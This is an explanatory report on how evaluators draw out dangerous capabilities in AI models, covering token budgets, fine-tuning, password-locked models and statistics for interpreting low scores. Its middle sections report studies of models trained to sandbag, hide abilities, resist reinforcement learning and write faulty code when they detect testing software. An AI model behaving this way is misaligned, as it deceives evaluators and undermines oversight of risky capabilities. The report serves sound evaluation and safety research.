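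Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, even when a task would take a person weeks, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, allows much more. The model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its work against some of the tests, while the rest stay hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, a task that Epoch AI estimates would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have ended that run after about 4% of the spending.

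MirrorCode's results may overstate the models' ability, because the models have probably seen the original open-source programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the successes, because models rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they had memorised. The scoring, however, lowers the models' results, because a program must pass every test to count as a success. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and still count as failures. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

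### What a large budget costs

Long runs cost less than you would expect from their token counts. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and paid less than $1 on average for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few.

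About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for at least 16 runs at AISI's highest cost, or about 100 at the average. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the same money would cover only two full runs. An evaluator pays more because a test needs many tasks and several runs of each. At an average of $10 per run, ten runs of each of 71 tasks cost $7,100 per model.

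Irregular suggests judging a budget by its *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the evaluator pays for runs in which the agent has already gone wrong. AISI proposes looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

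That point is a sensible choice for someone buying work from a model, but it can be too low for an inability claim. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets:

| Token budget | Average cost per attempt | Successes out of 20 | Cost per success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1 | $20 | 5% |
| 20 million | $3 | 6 | $10 | 30% |
| 50 million | $8 | 8 | $20 | 40% |

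The cost per success is lowest at a budget of 20 million tokens, where the model scores 30%. If the threshold is 35%, an evaluator who stops at that budget will conclude that the model is below it, even though the model reaches the threshold for an attacker who can spend $8 per attempt.

In the March study, AISI and Irregular tested only cyber tasks and did too few runs to measure success rates precisely. They also could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, though when both had the same type of scaffold, newer models used the extra tokens better than older ones.

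A model that uses more tokens isn't necessarily less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why models use more compute. They may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. A $60 run that replaces 20 hours of expert work is still cheap, so an evaluator can't dismiss a success that comes late in a run as too expensive to be useful.

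### Compute extrapolation

Evaluators once had reason to expect that extra tokens would stop helping beyond some point. Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program can check, and the models learn to think at length before answering. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that in early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, the longest thinking in training set the limit for useful thinking afterwards. If a model was trained with up to 100,000 tokens of thinking, raising its budget to a million would not help.

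Tillman uses *compute extrapolation* to mean that a model's performance keeps rising when it uses more compute per task than it did in training. Tillman sets the reference point *N* so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the comparison. A model that still improves at 10 or 1,000 times *N* shows compute extrapolation.

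Tillman describes it with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The *slope*, *p*, compares the actual improvement beyond *N* with the improvement that the earlier part of the curve predicts. If *f* is a curve fitted to the results below *N*, then *p* is the number for which this equation holds at a budget of *x*:

performance at *x* = *f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*N*)]

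Suppose a model scores 40% at *N*, and the fitted curve predicts 60% at ten times *N*. If the model reaches 50%, it has made half the predicted gain, so *p* is 0.5. If it stays at 40%, *p* is 0.

Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. That timing fits AISI and Irregular's finding that models from November 2025 onwards made much better use of large compute budgets on cyber tasks. Tillman also thinks the ceiling on extrapolation may often be extremely high or nonexistent. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model is extrapolating, because only its developer knows how much compute it used per task in training.

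As Tillman notes, dangerous-capability tests become much harder to run if he is right. A developer could once have argued that testing up to the training maximum was enough. With compute extrapolation, a flat stretch or a low score at that point is weak evidence of how the model would score at 100 times the budget. Forecasting that score from smaller runs requires knowing *p*, which may shrink as the budget grows. In the earlier example, the model that gained 10 points per tenfold increase would reach 52% at 100 million tokens if its slope held, but only 47% if its slope halved.

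### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on what it calls *minimum informative budgets*. The idea is to raise the budget until the model stops solving additional tasks, and to treat a low score as informative only at or above that budget. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 71 exercises with 2.5 million tokens, 46 with 10 million, 48 with 25 million and still 48 with 50 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 25 million tokens, and a test with 2.5 million would give little evidence about whether the model can solve the other 31 exercises.

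The evaluator would have to find this budget separately for each model and type of task, since newer models keep improving for longer. The HealthBench results also suggest checking how the runs ended. If most of them ended because the model began repeating itself, its performance may have levelled off only because the runs ended early. Running several separate attempts within the same total compute budget would test for that.

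For some models, finding a minimum informative budget may be too expensive for anyone. The evaluator can then base the budget on what the attacker in the inability claim could spend. Because token prices have been falling, the test has to cover what the attacker's money will buy by the claim's end date. If the attacker has $1,000 and prices halve before then, the evaluator should test with $2,000 worth of tokens at today's prices. A curve that is still rising at that point doesn't refute the claim, as long as the score stays far enough below the threshold. The evaluator has to weigh all the evidence to decide how far is enough and when to stop paying for longer runs.

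Readers need to know the compute budget to judge a low score, but published reports often omit it. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published descriptions of tests on their seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no limit on turns. Nearly half did not specify how many answers the model could submit.

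## Testing whether fine-tuning reveals the capability

A larger token budget does little to help a model that refuses the task or has had no practice with tools. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that OpenAI tested its model gpt-oss-120b on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

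A lack of agent training similarly hides ability. A model that has only been pretrained may contain the knowledge needed to repair a web server but produce plausible text instead of calling a tool. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training.

### Two ways to train the model

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator collects demonstrations, such as worked solutions to hacking exercises, and trains the model to produce text like them. This requires someone who can solve the tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires only a way to recognise a solution, but the model has to find some solutions on its own.

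The arithmetic of one common method shows why. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training compares each attempt's score *r*ᵢ with the group's average *r̄* and standard deviation *σ*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely. If all the attempts at a problem fail, they have the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will have at least one success in 57% of groups of eight. A model that succeeds in one of every thousand attempts will have one in only 0.8% of groups. Reinforcement learning that leaves a near-zero score unchanged is therefore weak evidence of inability, because the training may have had no successful attempts to reinforce.

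### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

To check how reliably fine-tuning reveals an ability, researchers need models that have the ability but don't show it, and they know of few natural examples. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made their own. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to restore the good answers without the password. Because they could measure the score with the password, they knew what full recovery would look like:

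recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

The locked models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and came from DeepSeek and Mistral. They wrote code, solved mathematics problems, explained faults in programs and answered multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

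The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, its scores stayed well below the level it reached with the password, however many answers they added. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

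Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject outside the locked set did not work well.

Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of demonstrations, worked less well when the locked behaviour was worse. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code and fault-finding, but did worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating one so weak that there were rarely correct solutions to reward.

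### Fine-tuning against prompting and steering

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering on locked models, including versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Some of these models were also *circuit-broken*, which means they were trained further so that their internal activity was scrambled when the password was missing. The tasks were writing code and answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective method, and the only one that worked on the circuit-broken code models. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting also worked, for example with a few solved examples in the prompt, but steering failed.

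Two papers from 2026 complicate that ranking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because it was the wrong kind. Ordinary steering adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues find a direction *v* along which honest and locked runs differ, then replace the activity's value in that direction with *t*\*, the value from honest runs:

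*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one layer. In one small model, locked runs had a value of −28 and honest runs had a value of +68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from the locked value to the honest one, then jumped. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to the honest value recovered nearly all of it. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but 44% for Gemma.

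The method needs a few pairs of runs in which the same model shows the ability and hides it. An evaluator who can get the model to show a dangerous ability already has proof of it, so the method is more useful when the evaluator can find the direction on harmless questions. Le and colleagues found it on school science questions and used it to uncover hidden hazardous knowledge. This works only if the same mechanism hides both kinds of knowledge. The method also did not restore coherent answers from circuit-broken models.

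*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a case in which prompting beat fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent for four locked versions of Mistral. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, and *LoRA* is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

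| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

Prompting did much better on the password-locked models, and no method did best in every column. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model averaged 28% over five trials, with a spread of 17 points either side. An evaluator who stops after one poor training run could miss an ability that the next run would reveal. Several training runs plus a few quick prompts are a better test than one run of the method thought to be best.

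### Locked models and ordinary ones

Evaluators often ask for fine-tuning because they worry about sandbagging. A password-locked model is a rough stand-in for a model that sandbags, but less clearly for one that underperforms because nobody has found the right prompt.

Locked models are probably easier to elicit than ordinary ones, partly because the lock can be a simple switch, whereas an ordinary model's failure may depend on its context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the strong behaviour into most of their models shortly before hiding it, so it may have been easier to bring out than an ability the model picked up from scattered text. In a small experiment with toy models, they trained the lock in from the start instead of adding it afterwards. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

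The experiments also leave out much of ordinary elicitation. A password-locked model can already do the task when it gets the right prompt. Recovering that performance doesn't show what the model could do with a better scaffold, or after enough training to learn something new.

So a training method that fails on locked models is a poor choice for a real test, but one that succeeds may still fail on an ordinary model. The best evidence that the results generalise is that fine-tuning works on different kinds of lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners hid abilities in models while another team tried to find them. The two models with hidden abilities were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Greenblatt's. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored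 the full hidden performance of both.

Training the model only to stop refusing reduced refusals to nearly zero but lowered scores on most tasks. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training examples much closer to the test. A "helpful-only" model, which almost never refuses, is therefore a sensible starting point for a capability test, but it does not replace training on the task.

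### Why fine-tuning can still miss an ability

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the argument for fine-tuning into steps. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must change the model's behaviour. Any of these steps can fail even if the model does nothing sophisticated.

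The demonstrations used for fine-tuning may not suit the model. Human-written solutions show how a person would do the task, and the model may have a better way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so training an agent to work like a careful human could make it worse. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something like this with program faults. Fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model far below its performance with the password, but fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate brought it very close.

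Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model find its own approach, but brings back the problem of a model that never finds a solution. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B to resist reinforcement learning. One version learned to answer biology questions wrongly, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from chance (25%) to over 50%. Another learned to pick the shortest answer, and its accuracy didn't change. A third wrote faulty code whenever it saw signs of AISI's testing software, passing about 20% of checks instead of 65%. Reinforcement learning failed on the most thoroughly trained copy, but supervised fine-tuning restored its performance in about 100 training steps.

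The demonstrations for that last repair came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers kept only the good ones. This qualifies the earlier result with Llama 7B, because a weaker model can supply useful demonstrations if the evaluator can throw out its mistakes. Neither kind of training has a reliable signal when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

There may also be too little data. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not cover the ability in question. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other AIs, and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the underperformance. This happened in the auditing game with a model called Oak, which hid its ability on a single set of hacking exercises. Training it on other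 tasks did not improve its hacking score. The searching team had no time to train Oak on the exercises themselves and wrongly cleared it.

Finally, the training may not converge, meaning that it never settles on good performance. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns on the job over a month by updating an internal memory, a skill it might have generalised from tasks that took days. Known methods for training such models become unreliable over long sequences, so an evaluator might be unable to train the model to show an ability it already has. Researchers can't easily test for this with a password-locked model, because they can only hide an ability they know how to bring out.

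An evaluator can replace unsuitable demonstrations with the model's own successful attempts, and can buy more data. If the score on the training tasks stays low, the training has failed, and the low test score is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The evaluator can check this without any new runs, since the training logs already contain these scores.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

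The opposite error is to fine-tune a model until it learns a new skill, then report that it already had the skill. In the auditing game, a password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 percentage points, but one demonstration raised it by 36, so the password does not account for all of the gain from the demonstration. One demonstration also raised scores by ten points on some tests for models that were not hiding any capability.

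Taylor and colleagues counted these gains as a problem because they were trying to tell sandbagging models from honest ones. If the goal is only to learn what a model can do, a ten-point gain in an honest model may just mean that the training fixed ordinary under-elicitation.

One way to tell revealing from teaching is to look at how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its *loss*, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits, and one that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0. The *excess description length*, or EDL, adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at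 the end:

EDL = Σ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before training on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, train on 100 examples and finish with a loss of 0.5 bits. The first drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 75 bits. The two models have the same scores as each other before and after training, but the first needed only a hint about what to do, while the second took in fifty times as much information.

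Donoway and colleagues also expect each further training example to add less when training reveals an ability, whereas each can add more at first when training teaches one, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the parts. In experiments they summarise, a model taught multiplication in one notation beforehand needed about 10 to 100 times less information for a related task. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, finds across several families of models that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

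The change to the model can also be tiny. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of billions, could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

A large gain from fine-tuning on a small amount of data doesn't by itself show that a model already had the capability. Models learn answer formats quickly, so if a test marks "B" as correct and "The answer is B" as wrong, scores will jump for reasons unrelated to the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore suggest scoring only the answer itself. Models can also learn a narrow trick from very little data. In the auditing game, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always responded the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. That gain doesn't show that the models already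 knew how to play.

Testing on unseen tasks exposes that kind of memorisation. If the evaluator changed the opponent's moves, a model that had memorised one game would start losing. An evaluator could also train a model on web-security exercises and test it on cryptography. If cryptography scores rise sharply after a few web demonstrations, the training can't have taught much cryptography, so the model probably had the skill already. But a lack of transfer doesn't prove that training taught the skill, since Oak had a hidden ability that training on other tasks never brought out.

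An evaluator who can find a model known to lack the skill can fine-tune it on the same demonstrations. If it improves as much as the tested model, the demonstrations are probably teaching the skill rather than revealing it. A model that lacks the underlying knowledge should also be much harder to train. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a model whose developers had removed text about biological hazards from its training data. It was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after the initial training.

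A skill that took 50,000 demonstrations to teach doesn't count against a claim of inability that assumes the attacker can only type into a chat window. If the attacker has the weights and can afford the training, the skill counts as much as one the model already had and fine-tuning revealed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to consider that second kind of attacker when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous someone could make the model after release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

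OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, which was available only through OpenAI's servers, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after fine-tuning, it should be below the threshold too.

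The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The fine-tuned model generally outscored the other open-weight models, but on most of the biology tests one of those models already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High, and the company released the weights.

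Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. The comparison therefore errs on the side of caution, making gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to the risk than it was.

The cybersecurity result is less convincing evidence of a limit on what the model could do. Fine-tuning barely raised the scores, but the failures that Wallace and colleagues describe include mishandled time limits, badly formatted tool calls and giving up early. Under METR's guidelines, several of these would be candidates for an easy fix. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and they had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries would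 be impractical against a guarded live network, but practical for someone searching a copy of a program offline.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods externally and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so METR could not recommend, for example, spending a year collecting expert demonstrations.

Developers of open-weight models are now expected to run this kind of test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before release, and adds that attackers can also edit weights, merge models or copy one model's skills into another. The Singapore Consensus expresses more doubt about what the results prove, saying it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

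When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content, it reasoned that its earlier worst-case results still applied because the new models had received no extra biology or cybersecurity data. That is a fair argument about the difference between the two sets of models, but it doesn't account for improvements in training methods and public data since August 2025, which an attacker can apply to either set.

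## Calculating what a low score supports and when to stop

A model might still have a capability even if its score stays low after an evaluator has repaired the tools, compared scaffolds, raised the token budget and fine-tuned the model. How likely this is depends mainly on how likely the capability seemed before the test and how likely the test was to find it if it was there.

### The calculation

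Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let *s* be the detection rate, the probability that the test would give a high score if it does. Assume for now that a model without the capability always scores low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability after a low score is:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has the capability and the test misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model lacks the capability.

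This example uses the invented values *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the capability and the test would miss 15 of them. The other 70 would score low because they lack it. So 15 of the 85 low scorers, or about 18%, would have the capability. If *s* were 0.9, the test would miss only three, so 3 of the 73 low scorers, or about 4%, would have it.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. If the previous model almost reached the threshold, an evaluator might start at 0.8. A low score on a test with *s* = 0.9 would then still leave a 29% chance that the model has the capability. A predecessor's results are only a rough guide, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

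Very low probabilities require very good tests. To get from 30% to 1%, the detection rate would have to be almost 98%.

A model without the capability sometimes scores high through luck or cheating, but this hardly changes what a low score means. If a tenth of models without the capability scored high, the 4.1% in the second example would rise to 4.5%.

Both numbers have to refer to the same claim. A test that would probably detect what a novice could do with the model may have a much lower detection rate for what a state could do with it.

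### Why more runs do not remove a shared fault

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but a fault in the set-up affects every run. If there is a 20% chance that the set-up hides the capability entirely, perhaps because a tool cuts off the error messages, the detection rate cannot exceed 0.8 however many times the test is run. With a prior probability of *p* = 0.3 that the model has the capability, the probability after a low score cannot fall below 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%.

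The table shows this for an invented test in which every run has failed. A capable model would pass 30% of runs if the set-up works and none if it is faulty. The last column shows what an evaluator would calculate by wrongly assuming that each run had a separate 20% chance of a fault.

| Failed runs | Probability of the capability, one shared fault | Probability if faults were separate |
|---|---|---|
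| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 13% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 0.01% |

Zero successes in 30 independent runs give a 95% upper limit of about 10% on the success rate, but only for this set-up. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of runs.)

After ten failures, nearly all of the remaining probability that the model has the capability comes from the chance that the set-up is hiding it, so the evaluator learns more from trying a different set-up than from an eleventh run. If a second set-up has an independent 20% chance of hiding the capability, enough failures in both bring the probability down to 1.7%. If the two set-ups share a command tool, and a fault in the first has a 60% chance of also affecting the second, the probability falls only to about 5%.

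Software can help an evaluator decide how many runs are enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a program that ends sampling once the estimate of a score is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. An evaluator could use the saved runs to test a second set-up, since optstop measures precision only within one set-up.

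METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy has a simpler rule. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either repeats all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold or treats the model as above it. The calculation has to correct for early stopping, because an evaluator who checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result will sometimes stop on a lucky one. METR sees little benefit in requiring 99% confidence, since the bigger uncertainty is probably whether the threshold is in the right place.

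### Estimating the detection rate

Evaluators can estimate *s* by running their whole procedure on control models that already have the skill, including password-locked ones, and counting how many score high. If nine out of ten do, the estimate is 90%, but with so few controls the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With *p* = 0.3, the chance that a low-scoring model has the capability could then be anywhere from 16% to well under 1%. Even if all ten controls scored high, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

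Controls also tend to make a test look better than it is. People know that a control has the skill because someone has already brought it out, so controls rarely include the models whose skills are hardest to find. Testers might also work harder on a model they know can do the task, so ideally they shouldn't know which models are controls.

An institute can also estimate its detection rate from past tests. Suppose it has tested 20 models and eight scored high. A second team then works on the other 12 and gets two of them over the threshold. At least ten models therefore had the capability, and the first team found eight of them, for an estimated detection rate of 80%. A year later, outside users show that another of the low scorers had it too, and the estimate falls to 73%. The estimate for those 20 tests can only fall further, because it leaves out any capable models that everyone has missed.

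A second team is most informative when it works differently from the first. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning runs that different groups carried out on the same two small models, eight on one and ten on the other. The runs tended to improve performance on the same problems. If that also happens with larger models and dangerous tasks, a second team that trains the model in much the same way may miss what the first team missed.

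METR also suggests comparing the evaluator's projections with how well agents perform later. For a fair check on elicitation, someone has to rerun the *same* model with newer methods, because a successor's better performance may come entirely from the new model.

All these estimates are rough. They might justify saying that *s* is probably between 0.6 and 0.9, but not that it is 0.83. They also come from past models and methods, and a new model may fail in a way that none of the controls did.

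### When to stop

Evaluators need a stopping rule in addition to the calculation, because *s* is never 1 and another week's work could always raise it a little. Each of the usual rules can lead them to stop too early.

Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator works on the development tasks until they have fixed or patched over every spurious failure. The evaluator must also have addressed either all major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the top five causes. The second option limits the work, but it lets the evaluator stop while fixes are still helping. Suppose fixing the top five causes has raised the score from 22% to 42%, four points at a time, and new types of failure keep appearing. The evaluator may then stop, even though two more such fixes would reach a 50% threshold.

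METR's rule also relies on faults that show up in the transcripts. METR acknowledges in its example protocol that some technique might improve the model's reasoning in general without any sign of this in the failed runs.

Many evaluators stop at *diminishing returns*, when the last few changes have added almost nothing to the score. This works if the changes were varied. If an evaluator has only tried 15 wordings of the same prompt, a flat score mainly shows that a sixteenth is unlikely to help. Fine-tuning might still add 30 points, as Hofstätter and colleagues' results with circuit-broken models suggest.

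A flat compute curve is a good reason to stop trying longer runs, but not to stop elicitation altogether. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains from extra compute as a property of their own protocol, so other scaffolds or tools could still produce larger gains.

Another approach is to stop once the evaluator has put in as much effort as the attacker in the claim could. That suits a claim about a single attacker, but a widely available model may have thousands of users trying different ideas. Suppose a month of work has a 5% chance of finding a simple trick that gets the model past the threshold. One team will probably miss it, but if 50 teams each search independently for a month, there is a 92% chance that at least one will find it. Any team that does can then publish it for everyone else.

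METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. METR considers a month of failed attempts by a developer's team "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have been unlucky and missed something simple, and progress in the field may later make the same gains much easier.

It makes sense to use several stopping rules together and report which ones the test satisfied. If the failures look real, varied changes have stopped helping and the compute curve is flat, *s* is probably higher than if the evaluator stopped because the money ran out. The calculation can show what further work is worth. With *p* = 0.3, raising *s* from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the probability that the model has the capability from about 8% to 6%. That reduction may be worth a month's work if the capability could cause mass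 casualties, but probably not if it would only enable petty fraud.

The evaluator can also stop by dropping the claim that the model is incapable. If the score is close to the threshold, it may take less work to treat the model as capable and add safeguards than to keep trying to prove that it isn't.

### Margins for later improvements

Even a thorough test can become outdated when someone publishes a better method, so evaluators add a safety margin to the score before comparing it with the threshold. In METR's protocol, this margin covers further elicitation and, where relevant, further training. The evaluators also declare that they believe the margin is large enough.

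The protocol converts results into a time horizon, so that the margin doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 covers four to 16 minutes, and each later level is four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds them up to get *L*. The horizon in hours is then:

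*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at higher levels. *L* is 3.34, so the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If the evaluator expects later methods to add half a level, the horizon to compare with the threshold is twice as long, 3.4 hours.

METR offered a bound that already includes a margin. If a model's horizon on this test was below one hour, METR thought that deploying it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR called this bound very conservative. The bound no longer helps with leading models, since METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, though on a somewhat different measure.

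METR (2024) ran its GPT-4 experiment to find out how large a margin for elicitation should be. Roughly a year of METR's work on scaffolds produced a gain of eight percentage points, with a range of about zero to 16. An evaluator who adds eight points for the coming year has about an even chance of adding too little, so adding 16 is safer.

Developers can also build in a margin by making the test easier to pass. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and counted the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeded in 12% of attempts on every task would average 12% but pass every task under this rule.

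### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore measured improvements by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They calculate this *compute-equivalent gain* in four steps:

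1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the new technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a model how to reason step by step. Google's PaLM came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller version's score by more than switching to the larger version would have. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used nearly nine times as much compute (540 / 62). That gives a compute-equivalent gain of about nine. Davidson and colleagues think this is too high, because the larger PaLM had too little training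 for its size and scored lower than it should have. They found smaller gains with more recent models.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above five, and some were above 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So an attacker who could never afford to train a larger model might still get some of its benefit.

An evaluator can convert a gain expressed as a multiple of training compute into a margin in points. Suppose scores on a test rise by ten points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the evaluator expects that, by the end of the period the claim covers, new techniques will raise scores as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. The margin should then be 10 × log₁₀(5), or about seven points.

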